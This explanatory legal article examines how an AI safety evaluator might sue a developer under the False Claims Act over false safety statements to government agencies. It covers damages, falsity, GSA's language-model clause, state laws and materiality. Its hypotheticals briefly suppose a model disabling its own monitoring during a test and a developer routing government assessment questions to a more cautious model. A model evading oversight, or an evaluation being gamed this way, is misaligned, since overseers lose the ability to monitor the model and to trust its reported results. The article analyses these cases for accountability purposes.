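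Congress expressly excluded federal taxes. A relator can't sue a developer for exaggerating its research spending to get a larger tax credit, even though that may cost the Treasury far more than the developer in the invented case did. She can only send a tip to the Internal Revenue Service, which, like the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays for information.

Applications for permits and export licences are also unlikely to count as claims, because the developer is asking for permission, not money or property. In 2000 the Supreme Court held, under the mail fraud statute, that a state's unissued gambling licences weren't its property. A court might well treat a permit for a data centre the same way. A request to lease federal land or use a government supercomputer would be harder to decide, since the land and the machine are government property.

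### Debts that a company hides

A company can also cheat the government by failing to pay what it owes, which is called a reverse false claim. The company must have concealed or improperly avoided an "obligation". This means an established duty to pay, even if the exact amount isn't settled, and it can include a duty to return an overpayment.

Many of the examples involve customs duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) describes a case against importers whose false declarations led their customs broker to understate the duties they owed. The court allowed the case to proceed even though the importers hadn't asked the government for money.

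Suppose the contract in the invented case gave the agency a $200,000 refund for any version of the model that the developer supplied without running the misuse test. The developer would owe the refund as soon as it supplied the untested version, and its false report would conceal the debt. Without such a term, a relator would have more trouble, because although the agency might be able to claim damages for breach of contract, a possible award isn't obviously an established duty to pay.

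Jeffrey Simoneaux, who worked at a DuPont chemical plant in Louisiana, lost for a similar reason. He alleged that the company had failed to report gas leaks as federal law required, and so had avoided penalties. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit held that a penalty regulators could have imposed but hadn't was not an obligation. On that reasoning, a developer that hides a dangerous incident to avoid a possible fine hasn't made a reverse false claim.

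### State and local money

About 30 states and the District of Columbia have their own false claims acts, most of which resemble the federal one and allow qui tam suits. They matter when a state university or city government buys a model with its own money. California's act covers local as well as state funds. New York's also covers some tax fraud by large taxpayers, which the federal Act excludes.

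Federal law allows a relator to add state claims to her federal suit if they arise from the same transaction. This could help an evaluator whose employer told the same falsehood to several governments. But each state has its own rules about penalties and awards, and in a state without a false claims act she might have no state claim to add. If that state bought the model partly with a federal grant, she may still be able to use the federal Act for that purchase.

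### What developers now sell to the government

In 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) refers simply to Anthropic's "$200 million Pentagon contract", whereas Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) gives the sum as a maximum. The difference matters because a relator can recover only for what the department actually spent. If it had paid $5 million under a $200 million agreement, the damages calculation would start from $5 million at most.

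In May 2026 the department reached agreements with eight companies. These too show which companies may sell AI to the military, but show little about how much it has bought.

Anthropic can't currently sell to the military. It had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department formally declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered the removal of its products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defence work.

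Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the government's actions. On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a separate supply-chain law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that this ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. As of November 13, Anthropic had challenged the ruling but the exclusion was still in force, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

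An exclusion stops a company from submitting new invoices, but a relator with evidence of a false claim on an earlier defence contract could still sue, generally within six years of the violation. Other companies could also make false claims about complying with the exclusion. For example, a defence contractor might be making false claims if it certified that it had stopped using Claude on a military project while its engineers carried on using it.

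Civilian agencies have been paying very little for AI. Under a purchasing scheme called OneGov, GSA negotiated prices between $0.47 and $1 per agency for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said prices would "eventually increase".

OpenAI's $1 deal ended in September 2026, and from October 1 agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal price. They can buy through OpenAI, a reseller or a cloud marketplace, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (2026) adds that the new agreement lasts 27 months, requires no minimum order and is open to state, local and tribal governments. Google has instead extended its $0.47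 offer a second time, to February 28, 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

GSA estimates that its AI deals have saved the government about $1.4 billion. That is money the government didn't spend, so the estimate doesn't show how large the possible claims are. OpenAI's pricing change matters more to a potential relator, because an agency that paid $1 for a year can now owe a substantial amount, and each request for payment is a separate claim.

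### The invented case in numbers

On top of triple damages, a company that loses owes a penalty for each violation, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets at between $14,308 and $28,619. Agencies normally raise such penalties every year. They didn't in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the necessary inflation figure, as OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains. (OMB is the White House budget office.)

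The six penalties in the invented case total between $85,848 and $171,714. The damages are much harder to calculate, because the agency received a working model for its $6 million.

The developer would argue that the agency lost only the difference in value between a tested model and an untested one. The D.C. Circuit took this approach in 2010, in a case against SAIC, a contractor that had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without disclosing conflicts of interest. The trial judge had told the jury to ignore the value of SAIC's work when calculating damages. The appeals court threw out the award but accepted that the government could recover everything it had paid if it proved that the work was worthless to the agency.

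Courts have been more willing to award the full amount when the government was giving a grant. In 2012 the Second Circuit awarded the full amount of a federal grant to Cornell's medical college for training researchers. The government had bought nothing for its own use, and the college hadn't provided the training the grant was meant to fund. An evaluator whose employer misreported safety work under a research grant could have a more valuable case than one whose employer sold an agency a chatbot.

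An agency that had used the model every day for six months would find it difficult to call it worthless. The relator's best argument for the full $6 million might be that the agency's own rules prohibited it from using an untested version at all. Otherwise somebody has to put a price on the missing test, which has no obvious market price. The table below uses a 10 percent loss as the alternative and also includes a $1 licence with a single invoice.

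| | Full price lost | 10 percent of value lost | $1 licence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Damages | $6,000,000 | $600,000 | $1 |
| Damages tripled | $18,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $3 |
| Penalties | $85,848–$171,714 | $85,848–$171,714 | $14,308–$28,619 |
| Total recovery | $18.09–$18.17 million | $1.89–$1.97 million | $14,311–$28,622 |
| Relator's share if the government intervenes (15–25 percent) | $2.71–$4.54 million | $283,000–$493,000 | $2,147–$7,156 |
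| Relator's share if she carries on alone (25–30 percent) | $4.52–$5.45 million | $471,000–$592,000 | $3,578–$8,587 |

The choice between the first two columns changes the relator's award roughly tenfold, far more than the government's decision whether to intervene does. Penalties make up less than 1 percent of the total in the first column and about 5 to 9 percent in the second.

These totals assume that the relator wins everything. Many cases settle, usually for less than triple damages. A judge may also reduce the multiple to double if the company cooperated fully and reported the violation to the government within 30 days of learning about it, before any case had begun and without knowing of an investigation. If the developer had met these conditions, the tripled $18 million in the first column could fall to $12 million.

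Neither column includes harm that a skipped test might lead to. If someone used the untested model to attack the agency's network, repairs could cost more than the whole contract. Courts have usually been reluctant to award damages for such indirect losses, although the Act's reference to damages that the government sustains "because of" the false claim might seem broad enough to include them. The relator would also have to show that the missing test would have prevented the attack.

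### When the licence costs a dollar

The government can collect penalties even if it lost nothing, so a $1 licence can still support a suit, though almost all of the recovery would be penalties. A free licence may not support one, because a developer that hasn't asked for any money may not have made a claim.

On a single $1 invoice, the relator would receive a few thousand dollars at most. She could receive more if the developer had made one false statement to GSA and then billed many agencies on the basis of it. If it billed 100 agencies $1 each, the penalties would total between $1.43 million and $2.86 million.

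The developer would surely object that such a sum violated the Constitution's ban on excessive fines, but the objection might fail. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million against a Florida cancer practice whose 214 false claims had cost Medicare only $755.54. The court gave weight to Congress's choice of a minimum penalty and to the harm fraud does to Medicare beyond the money lost. That precedent would help an evaluator with a nominal-price case, though a judge might still distinguish 100 one-dollar licences from 214 false medical bills.

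### Legal fees, odds and time

A relator's lawyer usually works for a percentage of her award. If the lawyer takes 40 percent, a relator who wins on the 10 percent measure with the government's help keeps about $170,000 to $296,000 before tax. A senior evaluator at a frontier developer may earn more than that in a year, and she could be risking her career by suing.

A losing defendant must pay the relator's legal fees, which makes smaller cases more practical. But her lawyer collects those fees only by winning, and under the U.S. Code the government doesn't reimburse her expenses if she loses. If the government declines a case and taking it through trial requires $2 million of the lawyer's time, winning would bring the lawyer about $2.2 million on the 10 percent measure, including the court-ordered fees and 40 percent of the relator's award. The lawyer would then need about a nine-in-ten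 chance of winning to break even on average. On the full-price measure, winning would bring in about $4 million, and an even chance would be enough.

Few declined cases have as much as a nine in ten chance of winning. The Justice Department has usually taken over fewer than a quarter of qui tam suits, yet the suits it pursued have brought in most of the money, partly because it tends to choose the stronger and larger cases. A relator who continues alone can at most double her share of the recovery, from 15 to 30 percent. If losing the government's help cuts her chance of winning by more than half, the larger share doesn't make up for it.

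She might also wait many years. Sixteen years after Heath sued Wisconsin Bell, the Supreme Court declined to discuss how to calculate his damages, partly because those issues were still "a long way away".

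## Which safety standards can make a developer's statement false

A relator who has found a claim for government money must also show that something about it was false. This is difficult with safety statements, because many are promises or judgements on which honest experts disagree. Many of the standards that developers say they follow are also voluntary, and a developer can ignore a voluntary standard without deceiving anyone.

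### Four routes to falsity

Congress didn't define "false" in the Act, so courts draw on the ordinary law of fraud. They recognise four main ways a claim can be false, and a relator can rely on several at once.

The simplest kind is a false statement of fact about what the government is paying for. If the developer in the invented case had billed a separate $50,000 for running the misuse test, that bill would be false.

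A company makes a false express certification when it says it has met a legal or contractual requirement that it hasn't met. The hypothetical developer did this when it falsely told the agency that it had run the test the contract required.

A company makes an implied certification when its request for payment suggests that it has complied with a requirement it doesn't mention. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in 2016 in a case about a Massachusetts mental health clinic. A teenage patient had died after a seizure, and her parents learned that most of the people who treated her lacked the proper licences. The clinic's bills didn't mention licences, but they listed particular kinds of therapy and staff, and the Court thought that anyone reading them would assume the staff were qualified. It compared the clinic to a job applicant whose résumé lists his retirement but leaves out that he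 spent it in prison for bank fraud.

The Court held that this route is open at least when a claim makes specific representations about the goods or services, and the company's silence about breaking an important requirement makes those representations misleading. The justices didn't decide whether a request for payment without such representations could be enough.

A Fourth Circuit case is closer to AI testing. Triple Canopy, a security contractor, supplied guards for an American airbase in Iraq under a contract that required the guards to pass a marksmanship test. According to the complaint, the guards couldn't shoot well enough, and supervisors falsified their scorecards. The company's invoices listed the number of guards and didn't mention marksmanship. In 2017 the court let the case proceed, because anyone reading an invoice for guards would probably assume the guards met the contract's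 basic requirements.

An agency that receives a bill for a model might likewise assume that the model has undergone the test in the contract. But the Ninth Circuit requires both of the Supreme Court's conditions to be met, and an invoice for "model access, May" may be too vague to meet them. An invoice that names the untested version would be better for the relator. The relator in the hypothetical case doesn't need this argument, because the developer also lied outright.

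The fourth route is a contract won by deception, which lawyers call fraudulent inducement. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled on electrical contractors in the Pittsburgh area who had secretly rigged the bidding for public works. They did the work, but the Court held that the fraud extended to every payment under the contracts. If the invented developer had won its contract by falsely claiming to have run the misuse test on all its earlier models, the relator could therefore challenge every invoice since the contract began, instead of only the six that followed the skipped test.

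### Sorting what developers say about safety

"We ran this test" is the easiest safety statement to prove false, because it describes an event. The relator needs the test log, or evidence that no log exists. Developers can also mislead with a true version of this statement. Suppose the contract requires 200 attempts at misuse with the model's safeguards switched off, and the developer makes 20 attempts with them on. The developer can truthfully say it ran a test, but it would be false to say it ran the test the contract requires.

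Omitting a bad result is harder to classify. A developer that reports four passed tests under the heading "results of our misuse testing", but omits a fifth that the model failed, has probably told a half-truth of the kind the Supreme Court described. If the developer reports no results at all, it may not have made a false statement, unless its contract required it to report failures and its invoices implied that it had. An evaluator who knows about an omitted result should therefore look at what else the developer told the agency.

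"We will pause if the model reaches this level" is a promise, and breaking a promise is, by itself, a breach of contract at most. In 2005 the Seventh Circuit considered the case of an Indiana university that had promised the Education Department not to pay its recruiters per student. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that failing to keep a promise isn't fraud, but "making a promise that one intends not to keep is fraud." A relator would therefore need evidence of what the developer intended when it made the promise. An executive's message saying that the company would never really pause, sent the week before it signed the contract, would be very good evidence, but a change of mind two years later wouldn't be. If the developer afterwards tells the agency that it has always followed its pause policy, that is a statement about the past, which is either true or false.

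"The model is safe" is usually too vague to be false, because no particular test result would contradict it. The statement is more useful to a relator if the contract defines "safe" or the developer adds a factual basis, as in "our testing shows that the model is safe". An agency would reasonably take the longer statement to mean that the developer tested the model and got good results.

"The model is below the danger threshold" may be the most important safety statement a developer makes. If the threshold is a number, such as giving working help with a cyberattack in at most 10 percent of 200 attempts, the statement is nearly as factual as "we ran this test". But safety frameworks often use phrases like "substantial help to an unskilled attacker", and somebody has to judge whether the test results meet that description. The best guidance from courts on such judgements comes from cases about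 hospices.

### When an expert's judgement can be false

Medicare pays for hospice care if a doctor certifies that the patient probably has six months or less to live. Three former employees of AseraCare, a hospice chain, alleged that it was billing for patients who weren't dying, and the government took over their suit. The government's expert read a sample of patients' records and concluded that 123 patients hadn't qualified. AseraCare's experts read the same records and disagreed. The jury mostly believed the government's expert.

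The trial judge then decided that she had given the jury the wrong instructions and ordered a new trial. She later ruled for AseraCare without holding one, reasoning that "the opinion of one medical expert alone cannot prove falsity" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2019). On appeal, in *United States v. AseraCare*, the Eleventh Circuit (2019) agreed that a reasonable disagreement between experts doesn't make a doctor's judgement false. But it overturned her ruling so that the government could look for further proof in the whole case record.

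The court gave three examples of what further proof might show. The doctor might have certified the patient without reading the records or otherwise learning about her condition. He might not have believed what he wrote. Or the records might have been so clear that no reasonable doctor could have reached his conclusion.

Six months later the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a different view in *Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020). An expert for former employees of a New Jersey hospice company thought that about a third of the patient files he reviewed didn't support hospice care. The company's expert thought that a reasonable doctor could have certified every patient. The trial judge dismissed the case because the former employees had shown only a difference of opinion. The Third Circuit reversed. Its answer to whether expert testimony could show that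 a certification was false was a "straightforward yes", as quoted in Constantine Cannon's *"Objective Falsity" Is Not Required Under the False Claims Act* (2020). According to Mintz (2020), the court held that one expert's challenge to a certification was enough to put the question to a jury.

The Third Circuit thought the trial judge had confused two elements of fraud, falsity and knowledge. A doctor's judgement can be wrong, and so false, even if the doctor honestly believed it, but the company is liable only if it also acted knowingly. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) therefore expected later cases in that circuit to depend on what the company knew.

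The Ninth Circuit also rejected the "objective falsity" test in 2020, according to Akin Gump's *When Can Opinions be False and Result in False Claims Act Liability*. In a case brought by a nurse who reviewed hospital admissions, the court held that a doctor's opinion can be false if the doctor doesn't honestly hold it or if it implies facts that don't exist. A court hearing a case against a California developer would probably follow that decision.

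Suppose a developer runs its misuse test, and the model gives working help in 30 of 200 attempts. The evaluator thinks this is substantial help to an unskilled attacker. The developer's review committee thinks it isn't, because most of the 30 answers contained information anyone could find online. The developer tells the agency that the model is below the danger threshold.

In the Eleventh Circuit, the evaluator would lose if she had no other evidence. She would have a much better case if the committee had never opened her results, or if a member had written that the model was plainly over the line but the contract was up for renewal. In the Third Circuit, her expert's testimony might be enough to let a jury decide whether the statement was false. The developer would then argue that it had believed the committee, and she would need a message like that from a committee member to rebut the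 argument. The disagreement between the courts probably affects how long her case lasts more than whether she wins.

AI developers have an advantage over hospices because people who test AI models still disagree about how hard to try to get round the safeguards, how many attempts to make, and what counts as a working answer, whereas doctors have long experience of predicting death and published guidelines for doing it. An evaluator would therefore find it very hard to prove that no reasonable person could have read the results as the committee did. A qui tam suit is better suited to cases where a company misreported the data or didn't believe what it told the agency than to scientific arguments about thresholds.

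### Which standards bind the seller

A relator who alleges a false certification must identify a requirement that the developer had to meet. The table starts with the standards that most directly bind a company selling AI to a federal agency.

| Standard | Must the seller follow it? | What would make a false statement about it useful to a relator |
|---|---|---|
| A test written into the agency's own contract | Yes | The developer misreports the test and asks for payment |
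| The General Services Administration's language-model clause | Yes, if the contract includes it | The developer claims or implies that it has complied |
| State AI safety laws | Yes, but it owes the duty to the state | The developer repeats the falsehood to a federal buyer, or its contract requires compliance |
| The developer's own safety framework | Not under federal contract law alone | The contract incorporates it, or the developer wins the contract by lying about it |
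| The White House accord, the June 2026 testing framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | The contract incorporates them, or the developer wins the contract by lying about them |

The ranking is based on legal force, and the lower-ranked standards often cover catastrophic risk in more detail. For example, a developer's safety framework may cover biological weapons at length, while the contract clause most likely to bind the developer is mainly about data.

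### The General Services Administration's clause

On September 28, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) issued clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk, the clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations and the resulting contracts. Officials may also add it to existing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations and plans to hold a formal rulemaking with public comments later.

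The clause applies if the language model is a "material feature" of the system the government is buying, and if government data will go directly into the model or come out of it. It covers chatbots, AI agents and AI-enabled document tools. According to Mondaq (2026), it drops out of the contract automatically if the contractor uses a model only for its own back-office work, or if the model is incidental to the purchase. The clause doesn't cover contracts that the Defense Department signs without GSA.

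A contractor that breaks the clause has broken its contract. It has made a false claim only if it also states or implies that it has complied when it asks for money. For a safety evaluator, the clause is useful to the extent that she can see a breach happen:

| Duty | Deadline or standard | Would a safety evaluator see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less truthful | 7 calendar days | Very likely, since she may have measured the change |
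| Give notice before adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days in advance | Often |
| Report a material violation of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge | Sometimes |
| Report a security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | Rarely, unless her own testing caused or uncovered it |
| Give the government means of oversight and an audit trail | "Commercially reasonable" means | Quite often, if she tests AI agents |
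| Make the model respond accurately and objectively | "Reasonable efforts" | Possibly |
| Protect government data, keep it out of training and delete it at the end | Throughout the contract and at its close | Rarely; engineers who handle data are better placed |

The seven-day notice is the duty closest to her work. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes it as covering any "material change that materially increases" bias, decreases guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. Suppose the invented developer updates its model, and the evaluator finds that it now refuses 80 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, down from 98 percent. The developer keeps billing without telling anyone about the change. She has both measurements and the date of the update, and if she can find out that the agency received no notice,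 she also has a clear breach. The developer might reply that a fall of 18 percentage points wasn't "material", which would be another dispute about judgement. If it had written "no material changes" in a monthly report to the agency, she would also have an express certification.

The clause sets two 72-hour deadlines. The deadline for violations starts when the contractor has actual knowledge, so an evaluator who tells her manager in writing makes the start easier to prove. The deadline for security incidents starts on discovery. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), after an incident the contractor must also use a federal cybersecurity reporting form and preserve evidence for 90 days. If another company supplies the model and withdraws it, the contractor has five business days from that company's notice to tell the government.

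The contractor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for people at the agency to supervise the model, intervene and trace what it did. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as searching for documents or acting as an agent, it must give the government a summary of the steps it records, both in an audit trail and in any user interface. The government isn't entitled to an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An evaluator might notice that an agent's summary leaves out a command the agent ran. The omission would likely be a breach if the system had recorded the command, but if the developer never recorded such commands, the evaluator would have to argue that the means of oversight as a whole weren't commercially reasonable.

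The accuracy duty is weak because the contractor need only use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. All models make mistakes, so a list of wrong answers wouldn't show that the contractor had failed to make reasonable efforts. An evaluator might have a stronger case with evidence that the developer told the agency it measured factual accuracy before each release when it had stopped doing so.

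The government also reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors, and can suspend its use at any time. These rights don't oblige the developer to test anything itself, but they could still lead to a false claim if a developer routed the government's test questions to a more cautious model than the one agency staff were using. The evaluators who set up that model would know about the deception long before the agency did.

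Most of the other duties govern where the contractor may store data, who can read it, how to keep it separate from other customers' data, and how to destroy it afterwards, including any model weights the contractor fine-tuned for the government. The clause doesn't appear to require any testing for loss of control or for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a developer could comply with it while selling an agency a model that nobody had tested for these risks.

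### Developers that sell through somebody else

The prime contractor, which signs with the government, must pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but only if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, telling GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

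If a cloud company hosts a developer's model on its own computers and the developer never handles the agency's data, the clause may not require the developer to report that an update weakened the safeguards. The cloud company must report the change but may not know about it, so it may go unreported without anyone lying.

A developer that sells through a prime contractor may still make a compliance statement of its own. The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and it can show this partly by collecting attestations, which are signed statements that a subcontractor meets the requirements. A developer that signs a false attestation may have caused the prime contractor to make a false claim, even though the prime contractor believed it. An evaluator whose employer sells through resellers should therefore find out whether it has signed any attestations and what they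 say about safety.

### What the drafts would have required

The clause went through two drafts, and the first would have helped an evaluator more in some respects. That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, would have let the government demand documents showing compliance, such as "system cards or equivalent documentation." A false system card could then have become a record that the developer supplied under its contract. When giving notice of weakened safeguards, the developer would also have had to describe how it evaluated the change.

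But the March draft would also have prohibited a model from refusing a government request because of the developer's own policies. It would have banned foreign AI components and covered contractors that merely used AI while doing other work. *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), a law firm article published on Mondaq, described a 200-person company that would have had to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance, although it bought the AI on standard terms that it couldn't negotiate.

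GSA's second draft, published on June 17, dropped the ban on foreign components but still required models to be "truthful" and politically neutral. It sorted suppliers into four roles, each with its own duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that those duties would have applied to developers with no direct government contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the draft let companies withhold trade secrets from the documents they supplied and gave them a chance to fix a breach before the government ended the contract for cause.

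The final version removed the four roles, softened "truthful" to "reasonable efforts" and limited incident reports to incidents that might affect government data. Each change makes it easier for a developer to comply with the clause and harder for an evaluator to prove a violation.

### Voluntary standards, and how a contract makes them binding

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI systems, but it sets no pass/fail thresholds. GSA's clause uses the framework's list of AI tasks to define which subcontractors the clause covers, but this doesn't oblige anyone to follow the rest of the framework.

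President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to set up a testing programme for the most capable models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and agencies will use classified cybersecurity benchmarks to decide which models qualify. The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call it "formally voluntary" but also the biggest federal intervention in the AI industry so far. A developer doesn't make a false claim by declining to take part, but it may well make one if it tells an agency that its model passed when it never submitted the model.

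On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A company that signed it and then appointed no auditor would have broken its promise to the president, but it would not have requested government money by signing.

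Federal contracts don't require developers to follow safety frameworks, and developers generally write the frameworks so that they can revise them. But an agency can make any of these documents a requirement by putting it in a contract. The Defense Department has done this with cybersecurity, by requiring suppliers to apply NIST's list of security controls for companies that hold sensitive government information. MORSECORP, one of the defence contractors that settled a relator's cybersecurity suit, scored itself 104 out of 110 on applying the controls. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was minus 142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

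That case would be a good model for AI because a voluntary standard became a contract term and the contractor had to report a number that someone could check. A similar AI contract might require the developer to run the tests in a named version of its safety framework on every model it supplies and to send the agency the scores. A contract that only mentions the developer's "commitment to responsible AI" would give a relator nothing to enforce.

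The contract's wording matters because the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals over federal contracts, treats an outside document as part of a contract only if the contract clearly identifies the document and shows that the parties meant to include it. If the contract names the safety framework without a version or date, the developer could argue that it only had to follow whichever version was in force at the time, including one it had recently weakened.

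A developer can also make a false statement to an agency about a voluntary standard before there is any contract. If it writes in its bid that it withholds any model that fails its framework's tests, but it has already released two that failed, it may have won the contract by deception. This can be so even if the agency didn't require the developer to follow the framework, as long as the false statement was material, meaning that it bore on the agency's decision.

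### State laws on AI safety

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much more relevant to evaluators' work than GSA's clause. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and, with each new model, publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, but the law separately protects some employees who report dangers.

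New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Mondaq's *AI* also reports that Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models.

A developer that files a false report under one of these state laws hasn't, by doing so, made a false federal claim, even if it has federal contracts. Contracts often require companies to obey all applicable laws, but judges tend to be wary of treating every breach of such a general promise as fraud. A relator would have a stronger case if the contract named the state law, or if the developer also sent the false report to its federal customer.

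State filings can still be good evidence. Suppose a developer told California that users had defeated its model's safeguards, and in the same week told a federal agency that there had been no safety incidents. The two statements can't both be true. An outside auditor's findings in Illinois might similarly contradict what a developer told the agency. A state report doesn't trigger the public disclosure bar by itself, though a newspaper article about it could.

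Congress may replace some of these duties. A discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would, for three years, override state laws on AI model development. Lau and colleagues report that it would instead require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. An audit report to a federal regulator wouldn't be a claim either, but it could more easily reach the officials who buy AI. If they relied on a false report, it might support a suit.

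### A bill that would require new certifications every 90 days

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. It would cover companies that hold or are seeking Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. These details come from The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

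The companies would report how they vet staff, control access and protect their models from theft. They would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions by their models and other "concerning" behaviour, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would supply this information when they bid, then certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a serious national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

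This would be a large change for a safety evaluator. Suppose she watches a model disable its own monitoring during a test in March, and in April her employer certifies that its earlier report, which mentions no such incident, is complete. The company would have made a dated, express statement to its customer about the thing she tests for, so she wouldn't need to infer a certification from an invoice or look for a promise in a contract she has never seen. The company would also have to certify again at least every 90 days until it disclosed the incident or stopped being covered. A false report in the bid could also support an argument that the company won the contract by deception.

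The bill wouldn't require safety tests, so a company that never looked for dangerous behaviour might have less to report than one that looked carefully. Companies would also argue about which behaviour was "concerning", much as hospices argue about which patients are terminally ill. The developer in the invented case would be exempt because its $12 million a year comes from a single agency and would fall far below the threshold even if that agency were part of the Defense Department.

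In mid-October, S. 5601 was still a proposal before the Senate Armed Services Committee. In an interview with Fox, Banks has also discussed similar reporting requirements in the annual defence bill. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Defense Department issue "voluntary guidance" for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. If Congress passed the Senate version at the end of 2026, the department would have 180 days to write the regulations, so the first certifications probably wouldn't arrive before the middle of 2027.

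## When a false safety statement matters enough, and what the company must have known

A relator who shows that a developer made a false safety statement must also prove that the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay and that the company acted knowingly. Companies fight hard over both elements, because without them almost any breach of a government contract could count as fraud.

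### How courts decide whether a falsehood mattered

The leading decision on materiality is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), about the Massachusetts clinic whose staff lacked licences. The Court rejected a lower court's view that the clinic's violations were material simply because state regulations expressly made proper supervision of staff a condition of payment. It told judges to consider how the government would probably have acted if it had known the truth. According to Warner Norcross + Judd's *Executive Summary of SCOTUS Opinion in Universal Health Service v United States*, the Court called this standard "demanding" and excluded "minor" or "insubstantial" violations.

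A contract that makes a safety test a condition of payment helps the relator but doesn't decide the case. "What matters is not the label the Government attaches to a requirement," the Court wrote, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Supreme Court* (2016). The justices worried that agencies could label every requirement a condition of payment. They gave the example of a health-care contractor that has to buy American-made staplers. On the government's theory, it could commit fraud by billing for health care without disclosing that it used foreign staplers. A requirement can also be material without the label. For example, a company that sells guns to the government should realise that they have to shoot, even if the contract doesn't say so.

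Courts also ask whether the violated requirement went to the essence of the bargain, which means comparing what the government wanted to buy with what it got. The Fourth Circuit applied this test to Triple Canopy, a contractor whose guards in Iraq allegedly couldn't shoot well enough. The court thought guards who can't shoot straight matter to the government as much as guns that don't shoot. It also inferred from the falsified scorecards that the company knew marksmanship was important.

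A misuse test could matter much more in one AI contract than in another, depending on how the agency uses the model. An agency that puts a chatbot on its public website has strong reason to care whether strangers can get it to help them do harm, but one that gives the same model to ten clerks to summarise letters has much less. The size of the breach also matters. If the contract requires 200 attempts at misuse and the developer makes 198, a court would probably call the violation minor.

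The strongest evidence on materiality is often how the government handled payment. A relator can point to times when the agency refused to pay other companies over the same breach, and the company can point to times when the agency knew about the breach and still paid in full. The Court called such payment "very strong evidence" that a requirement isn't material. Agencies haven't bought large language models for long enough to leave much evidence of either kind, so both sides in an AI case might have to argue about what the agency would have done.

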